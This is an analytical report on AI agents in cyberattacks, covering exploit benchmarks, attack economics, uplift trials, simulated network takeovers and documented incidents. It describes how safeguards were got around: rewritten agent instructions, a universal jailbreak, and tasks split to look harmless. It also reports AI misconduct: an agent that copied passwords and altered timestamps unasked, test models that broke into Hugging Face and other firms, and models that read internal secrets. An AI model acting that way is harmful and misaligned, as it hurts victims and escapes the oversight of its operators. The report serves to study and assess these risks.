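In other respects, the test understates the danger. Some of the 898 flaws are probably impossible to exploit, so no agent could score 100%. Two hours was also too short for Mythos Preview, which was still finding new exploits after six hours. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 cases, but in 90 of them it used a flaw other than the one assigned, which would make no difference to an attacker. Sometimes the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, it had given up on the assigned flaw and looked for another.

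The companies' safety filters greatly limit what an attacker can get from these models. With OpenAI's normal filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it had taken any action. An attacker must therefore get around the filters or use a model that runs on the attacker's own machines. In 2026, the security firm Forescout tested eight models on two training exercises far simpler than ExploitGym. Four built the easier exploit, including two open models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 also built the harder one. A year earlier, 93% of the models the firm tried had failed to develop an exploit, even with a person guiding them. But success on these exercises may not carry over to real software, since GLM-5's successor exploited only four of ExploitGym's flaws.

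### Later scores

ExploitGym scores rose quickly over the summer, partly because companies changed how they ran the test. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported scores of 39.5% for a specialised version of GPT-5.5 and 25.95% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version had scored 13.4% in May, and its score almost doubled probably because the test allowed more time or used other settings.

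In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 42.4% for the new model, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own two models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the two-hour results. Comparing Astra with Sol is fairer, and Astra solved about 40% more flaws than Sol.

Scores on old flaws may also be inflated, because a model could have seen the patches and technical write-ups during training. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months. Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 100% on the original ExploitBench. Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on how long it could work. Memory may explain only part of the drop, since the new test also required exploits to work on official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not be exploitable.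 Still, Astra's 39% is more relevant than its 100% to an attacker hoping to use a patch before victims install it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test that sets goals on real, current systems and leaves the agent to find a way in without being given a flaw. Astra reached 86 of 226 goals, and Sol reached 34. Neither model reached any in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI says separate assessments led by experts found that Astra could run its own code in hardened browsers. The findings may differ because "hardened" was defined differently or because the agent received different amounts of help.

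### What an exploit costs

On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $260 in computing per successful exploit. It cost $34.55 per flaw across all 898, or about $31,000 in total, and succeeded on 120. The successful runs alone cost about $23 each on average, but an attacker also pays for the runs that fail. Only 21 of the 120 exploits also worked with the defences on, which raises the cost to nearly $1,500 per exploit, not counting the reruns.

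Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, offer a rough comparison. A flaw in one can let a thief empty it. In a December 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. It found two that it could exploit, at a total cost of $3,476, and the simulated thefts would have brought in $3,694. Unlike the other figures, this cost includes the search for flaws.

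| Test | Model | What the figure covers | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts, 2025 | GPT-5 | Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | $1,700 |
| ExploitGym, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Exploiting a known flaw, defences off | $260 |
| ExploitGym, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The same spending, counting only exploits that also worked with defences on | $1,500 |
| Windows patches, 2026 | Mythos Preview | Turning a patch into control of the machine | $2,000 |

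All of these figures exclude the labor cost of setting up the tests, writing the harnesses and checking the results. They also apply only if the attacker can buy access to the model at the normal price. Forescout's figure of under $0.70 per task is not comparable, because it comes from DeepSeek 3.2, which failed to build an exploit.

Costs will probably continue to fall. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs would cost substantially less than Sol's if both models were priced the same per unit of text. Xiao and colleagues compare their $2,000 with weeks of an expert's time. An expert can cost more than $2,000 a week, and few are available to hire.

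### When an attack pays

A cheaper exploit matters most when an attacker has few possible victims. Suppose it costs an attacker *F* to build an exploit and *m* to try it on each target. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each success brings in *V*. An attack on *n* targets is then profitable when

*n*(*pV* − *m*) > *F*

The left side is the attacker's expected income from all the targets, minus the cost of reaching them. For example, take the invented figures *p* = 0.1, *V* = $500 and *m* = $10. The attacker expects to make $50 from each target and spends $10 on it, leaving $40 towards the cost of the exploit. The number of targets needed to break even is therefore *F* divided by 40:

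| Cost of the exploit (*F*) | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 500 |
| $2,000 | 50 |
| $200 | 5 |

If 300 clinics use Mailroom, they are worth $12,000 to this attacker. With so few clinics, a $20,000 exploit would lose money, so they are safe. If the exploit cost $2,000, the same attack would make a profit of $10,000. Building an exploit costs about the same however many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. Zhuo and colleagues predict that agents will open up niche software to attack by making exploits cheaper to build.

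### Other limits on attackers

The argument depends on *F* being the cost that holds attackers back, which it often isn't for popular products with ready-made exploits. Attackers still have to find an exploit that works. According to Peterson, VulnCheck's staff accepted only about 45% of the supposed exploits they reviewed on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, down from about 51%. But sorting through a few bad ones costs much less than writing a new exploit.

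*F* matters more for a program like Mailroom, but the measured costs may not apply to it because they come largely from well-known software that any attacker can download and test. An attacker might have to buy a copy of Mailroom, or persuade a clinic to give them access, before an agent could start. On the other hand, a small vendor is less likely to have switched on every defence, which would make the exploit cheaper. None of the tests shows which effect is larger.

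The cost of reaching each target can also matter more than the cost of the exploit. If the success rate in the example falls from 10% to 1%, the attacker expects $5 from each clinic but spends $10 on it, losing money even if the exploit is free. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to profit at such low success rates, which depends on automation making each attempt extremely cheap. At $1 per attempt, the attacker would keep $4 per clinic, and a $200 exploit would pay for itself after 50 targets.

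Xiao and colleagues say that attackers who have an exploit must still find targets, deliver it and avoid detection. They think a shortage of experts who could build exploits was historically the tightest limit. Agents may now help with some of the later steps too. In Irregular's simulations of whole attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, though, against Sol's 51%, so a defender who watches for intruders may still keep *p* low.

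An exploit's reliability also affects *p*, and some attackers get only one chance. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complicated. If agents can regularly make exploits this much more reliable, they will raise the income from each attack and lower the cost of the exploit.

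Once attackers have access, how easily they can turn it into money depends on the target. A thief who exploits a smart contract receives the cryptocurrency directly, so one valuable target can justify the whole effort. In a simulation by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 contracts that real thieves had already exploited. Someone who steals a clinic's records still has to find a buyer or extort the clinic, then move the money without exposing who received it. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to help attackers make money by picking out whatever is most valuable on each victim's system, but they did not measure this.

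The risk of arrest also remains when the exploit becomes cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker treats the danger of prison and the trouble of laundering money as a fixed cost of $10,000 per campaign. At $40 per target, lowering *F* from $20,000 to $200 reduces the break-even point from 750 targets to 255. Without the extra cost, it would fall from 500 to 5. Mailroom's 300 clinics would still become worth attacking, but a program with 100 users would not. A government spy service faces little risk of arrest and doesn't need to sell what it takes, so a cheaper exploit could change its choices more.

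So far, attackers haven't visibly moved to obscure software. Greig reports that, according to GTIG, they still concentrate on devices that guard the edge of a network and on business software exposed to the internet. These products are widely used, which fits the old economics. But a move to obscure software could be missed, because investigators are less likely to examine an attack on a program with 300 customers, and a flaw without a CVE number cannot appear in CISA's catalog.

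## What agents let unskilled people do

An amateur who can afford a $2,000 exploit for Mailroom might still not know how to use it. They would have to find clinics that run the program, reach the clinics' servers and recognise what was worth stealing. If agents can do this for people who can't, the number of attackers could grow, whereas cheaper exploits mostly help existing attackers. Researchers have tested this by measuring how much better people do when given AI, a difference they call uplift, and by having agents attack simulated networks on their own.

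### A trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned it. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. Half could use AI chatbots, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but had to carry out any advice themselves. The other half could not use AI.

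Participants had up to eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The challenges formed three chains, each amounting to a complete attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical users. These gains were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

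However, the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If, for illustration, 39 novices had AI, another 39 did not, and about 30% of all 78 finished the easiest chain, an observed gain of 18 percentage points would be consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 40 points.

Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users 1.4 times faster. Those figures weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI were less skilled as a group than those without it, and the comparison understates how much time AI saved.

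Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots gave novices some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue, without making them much better at each later step. The models' safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

### The same challenges with an agent

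RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

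Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that had defeated technical users with chatbots. That is plausible, but the retest had no novices in it:

| | Trial with chatbots | Retest with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who attempted the challenges | 157 novices and technical users | Claude Code, prompted by RAND's researchers |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
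| What the AI could do | Give advice | Run commands and act on the results |
| Comparison group | Participants without AI | None |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |

This is a before-and-after comparison in which the model, the harness and the date all changed at once, and researchers replaced the novices as the users. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't measure the uplift from agents, and it can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of letting the model run commands.

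The software around a model can make a large difference on its own. Anthropic describes an experiment in which language models attacked ten test networks of 25 to 50 machines. The models failed almost completely until researchers added a toolkit that translated their plans into the right commands. With the toolkit, they took over five networks fully and four partially.

A real novice might also fail at steps a researcher would manage, such as installing the agent, noticing that a process had stalled, or rewording a refused request. Testing this would require another trial, with novices randomly assigned to use no AI, a chatbot, or an agent that runs on the same model as the chatbot.

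In one hacking competition, agents seemed to help experts more than beginners. Hack The Box, a training company, compared 120 teams that used agentic AI with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Teams presumably chose whether to use agents, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a beginner who can't tell a promising lead from a dead end may let an agent spend hours on the wrong one. That matters less on challenges like RAND's, which the agent could finish almost unaided.

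RAND's researchers also saw one agent find a system that a different model had already partly broken into, and save time and money by building on that progress. An unskilled attacker could likewise benefit from an earlier break-in that the victim hadn't fully cleaned up.

### Taking over a simulated company

AISI's own tests involve no human attacker. It builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and gives an agent a goal and access to one of them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI planted weaknesses in it that allow a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. It now estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, although its research paper estimated 14.

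That paper, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table combines its results with AISI's results for newer models, from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

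| Model | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |

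By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to finishing the range on average, according to The Decoder.

Some steps are harder than others. The best run in the research paper also reached 22 steps, but AISI estimated that those would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for all the steps. The last ten steps therefore made up more than half of the work, and counting steps understates how much a model has improved when it completes them.

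AISI also found that letting agents run for longer, by raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, improved results by up to 59%. This required no technical skill from the person running the agent, so an attacker can make up for some of what they don't know by paying for longer runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model.

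In a separate set of tests, AISI estimates the longest individual security tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the tests can no longer measure their limit accurately. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, so the recent estimates are rough.

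Progress on attacking industrial equipment came later. The best models in the research paper completed, on average, fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps in Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

### A better-defended network

The Last Ones is small and weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on a range with stronger security and no planted route in. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company separates its office, management and research systems, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs protective software on its machines. An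 agent starts with a connection to the network but no account, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed the test in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models received only the goal. They ran experiments, combined findings from different systems and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

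The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router let an agent pass off its connections as internal ones, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

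Even with those caveats, the results make part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, out of date. According to TechInformed, it said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from simple errors. That matched the evidence at the start of 2026, when no model had completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts that April, which still wasn't reliable, but the 12 successes in 12 runs are, at least on that one network. GPT-6 Astra often failed in the simulated attacks run by Irregular, so reliability still depends on the scenario.

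The International AI Safety Report also said that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Success on a simulated network can't refute that, because the claim is about real incidents.

### What the simulations leave out

No one was defending these networks while the agents attacked. The Last Ones had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate warnings and cut the agent off. A security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a paper that adds AI defenders to simulated networks, found that the defenders significantly reduced attackers' success. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, though they warn that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders'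 skill.

AISI gave the agents a connection to a small network, so they didn't have to break in, and on The Last Ones it had guaranteed that an attack route existed. A real intruder may face thousands of machines, with no map and no assurance that any of them lead to something valuable. But real companies also have forgotten servers and employees who fall for fake emails, and Zero Energy had neither. It is hard to say whether an ordinary company would be easier or harder for an agent to attack than Zero Energy. A clinic with an unpatched Mailroom server and no security staff would probably be easier.

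Simulations also leave out the risk of arrest. This risk matters particularly for novices, who may not know how to hide their identity or realise that the agent has left evidence on their own computer.

AI companies can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban users, but AISI's runs on Zero Energy didn't test any of these measures. They will stop some people, but they have gaps. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried with GPT-5.5. A novice can copy a jailbreak, even though developing one may take an expert. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

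Bans don't work on an open model that someone runs on their own hardware. In July, AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. On individual tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest advances.

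### Could is not does

The tests measured what agents can do under stated conditions. They suggest that an unskilled person with access to a weakly defended network could use an agent to take it over, if the model complied and nobody intervened. They don't show whether anyone does this or how often, which depends on how many people want to attack, which targets they choose and whether they get caught.

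Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was open to the public, so doubters argued that its release should have started a wave of attacks if high scores alone were enough to cause one.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview first took over The Last Ones, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but this leaves open whether agents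 are enabling attacks by novices who previously could not have broken into anything.

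## Documented attacks that used coding agents

Commands on a hacked server look much the same whether a person or an agent sent them, so investigators usually learn about an agent from another source. The company that runs the model may notice suspicious requests, or the attacker may leave the agent's records on a publicly accessible server. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), every AI-run operation that the security firm reviewed came to light in one of these ways, rather than through the victims' own defences. The documented cases therefore come mostly from attackers who used a monitored service or were careless.

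### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

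The operators had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools. Their own program split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The agents then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

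People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as launching an exploit, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network and deciding which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't define the unit it is counting. If the unit is a command, an attack that uses a network scanner would also count as mostly automated. The short list of human approvals is better evidence of Claude's independence, because a scanner can't choose a suitable exploit or judge which documents are worth stealing.

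Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the campaign, banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It did not publish indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records). Check Point Research reports that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason.

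The criticism is fair, but it affects some claims more than others. Anthropic could read what the operators asked Claude to do and how Claude replied, so it was well placed to describe the agent's role. It knew less about the victims' networks and any work the group did without Claude. Outsiders could not check either set of claims. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because the case was embarrassing but also good advertising for Claude's abilities.

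### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single criminal broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Researchers recovered the attacker's records from servers the attacker controlled, a kind of evidence the espionage report lacked. The intrusions affected tax records, civil registry data, vehicle records, patient files and electoral systems. Check Point Research does not say how many agencies the attacker tried and failed to enter.

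The operator used Claude Code to write exploits, map the agencies' networks and help gain greater privileges. The operator also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data taken from the servers, and used that analysis to give Claude new tasks.

Claude at first identified the requests as attacks and refused them. The operator got around this by changing the standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of each session, and later sessions complied. After taking over a civil registry server, the agent copied the server's password file and altered timestamps without being asked to do either. Altering timestamps can help hide an intrusion.

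The records contain 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The operator averaged 32 prompts per session and about one prompt for every five commands, and so directed the work much more closely than the spies had. Check Point thinks AI let one person operate on the scale of an advanced team. The nine breaches make that plausible, but records of what the operator delegated to an agent don't establish how much the same person could have done by hand.

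### Bissa Scanner

In another campaign in the same digest, the operator used the agent to work on the attack software rather than to carry out the attacks. The software, Bissa Scanner, breaks into large numbers of websites automatically. Researchers described it in April 2026 after finding its operator's exposed server. It used the React flaw, CVE-2025-55182, to attack sites built with Next.js, one of the affected toolkits. The operator scanned millions of addresses and had more than 900 confirmed successes.

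That is a success rate of at most about one in a thousand, which fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument about cheap attempts. However, conventional software made these attempts. The operator used Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw, to understand the scanner's code, fix bugs, improve its data collection and pick out the most valuable break-ins. Check Point Research found no sign that the operator needed to bypass Claude's safeguards, perhaps because much of this work resembles ordinary programming.

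Whether these 900 attacks count as AI attacks depends on the definition, because an agent contributed to the platform behind all of them but may not have carried out any of the break-ins. The platform had been running since September 2025, about three months before React disclosed the flaw, so neither the flaw nor the agents' work on it can explain why the operation began.

The scanner also collected keys for AI services, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, from configuration files on the hacked sites. Someone with a stolen key can use a model at the owner's expense. If they use it for an attack, the activity will appear under the owner's account in the AI company's records. Check Point expects attackers to use the keys this way, which would make the AI companies' monitoring less informative.

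### An exploit with an invented severity score

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google linked to AI. The evidence for that link came from the exploit itself, a Python script that well-known criminals planned to use against many targets at once. The script used a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login.

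GTIG pointed to several features of the script:

- It contained many explanatory notes of the sort found in programming tutorials.
- It included a severity score that a model appeared to have made up.
- It had detailed help menus and tidy, textbook formatting, which are typical of code written by language models.

Based on these clues, GTIG has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. It doesn't believe the model was Google's Gemini, but it has not identified which model they used.

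The script's tutorial-style text and invented severity score are much stronger evidence that a model wrote it than that a model found the flaw. Criminals rarely include either in their own code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. GTIG argues that this was a logic flaw, a type that models are good at spotting. Human researchers find such flaws too, so this makes AI discovery more likely but doesn't prove it. The script also doesn't establish whether its authors used a coding agent or copied code from a chatbot.

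An attacker can remove this kind of evidence in a few seconds by deleting the notes and the false score, or can ask the model to leave them out, so an exploit without them may still be AI-written.

GTIG told the tool's vendor about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit. It reported no victims. If GTIG did stop them, the best-known AI-built zero-day did not add to the number of attacks.

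### Banks in South Korea

A series of breaches hit South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike traced them to infrastructure running ARTEX, a Chinese-developed system of AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that the attacker stole data.

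The attacker had left folders open to the internet. These contained ARTEX settings and Claude Code session histories, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. The targets in these records overlapped with the institutions already named in the press, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The breaches exposed customers' personal and credit card data, and some caused outages.

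ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, which the attacker probably accessed through a reseller. Claude Code is a harness that can run models other than Claude, and the attacker ran some Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the requests went to its own models, but it would probably not have seen those sessions.

CrowdStrike thinks the attacker may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026). The records contained no specific plan for making money. If the attacker had no such plan, the calculation of when an exploit pays for itself doesn't apply here, and cheap agents may also attract people who attack out of curiosity or for status.

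CrowdStrike blames the breaches on the banks' weak security as well as AI, and believes the weak security let the attacker in (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). A less capable tool or a patient person might have found the same openings.

### CyberStrikeAI and the attacks on Japan

Investigators soon also found ARTEX on servers used against Japanese companies. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that they identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches. Finding ARTEX on the servers is good evidence that the attackers had it, but doesn't prove that ARTEX carried out every break-in linked to those servers.

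TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, then examined three other server environments that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how much AI's role varied among them:

| Operation | What AI did | What the attacker went after |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 agents handled tasks from the first search to the final report | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan |
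| A 24-day campaign, August and September 2026 | A language model helped a person plan and build tools | AI services with computing power to steal, and a mapping server that still had its default password |
| At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 | AI helped an experienced operator write tools and scripts | Network devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, and servers running Oracle's WebLogic |

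CyberStrikeAI is an open-source penetration testing tool that attackers had previously used against Fortinet's firewalls. In the Japanese operation, its agents searched for flaws and checked whether they were real. The agents could also exploit the flaws, control the hacked machines, copy data and produce fake login pages in Japanese. The server held a report on each of the 19 organisations, all in the same format and each with an index of evidence. TrendAI concluded that the platform had produced the reports automatically, since a person's working notes would have been less uniform.

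The 19 organisations are those whose systems the platform tested for weaknesses. TrendAI did not say how many of them the platform breached. The platform can carry out a whole attack, but it may not have completed one against every target, or even most of them. TrendAI also doesn't know which models the agents used.

The Hacker News' account of the three operations describes a specific theft only in the second, where a person was in charge. That attacker tried a default password, which hardly required an agent, and took property and business records, Windows login details and email data from the mapping server.

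TrendAI itself is cautious about AI's role. In *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026), Trend Micro notes that attackers still enter through old, internet-exposed systems and configuration mistakes. In the English version, the researchers say that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although agents can try thousands at once.

Attackers had also used agents against Japanese targets before October. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group with suspected links to China had used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool kept a running map of the target's exposed systems, and the other searched for flaws and checked them.

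In November, the Japan Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Centre (JPCERT/CC) announced that about 1,000 servers suspected of supporting AI-driven attacks had been online since October. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most hosted platforms such as ARTEX and appeared to be looking for flaws and trying to steal configuration files. One server contained traces of an Anthropic programming tool.

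This server count is the largest number in any of these cases, but it may overstate the number of attackers. One attacker can rent many servers, and some of the machines may belong to legitimate testers, since ARTEX is a testing tool. JPCERT/CC began its investigation in early October, so the total can't show whether there were fewer such servers in the summer.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

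In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend but didn't know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said its own models had caused the breach during a security evaluation. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

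The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's agents also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on the company's own internal systems, including credentials for a tool that monitors its security.

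OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. In its technical report, OpenAI sets out stronger network and access controls for its research systems, regular automated security tests and a centralised process for responding to incidents. It also plans to monitor more of the reasoning its models write as they work.

Just over a week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year. Nobody noticed at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). Meta reported similar incidents. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models on real websites.

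Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test run by the security firm Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the methods were basic. In one case the model guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used login details found in a public code repository. It stopped after it identified the companies as real. Google says it contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July and has fixed all the known problems.

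These incidents are few and come from tests designed to bring out hacking skills, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents break into systems during ordinary work. Companies took months to disclose some of them, so the public list is probably incomplete.

Unlike the criminal cases, the Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. It is arguably also the first publicly reported attack to run from start to finish without a person directing it. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had good reason to record the intrusion as a hostile attack.

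### From cases to frequency

The Mexican case is documented well enough to prove, by itself, that one person can use commercial AI tools to break into several government agencies.

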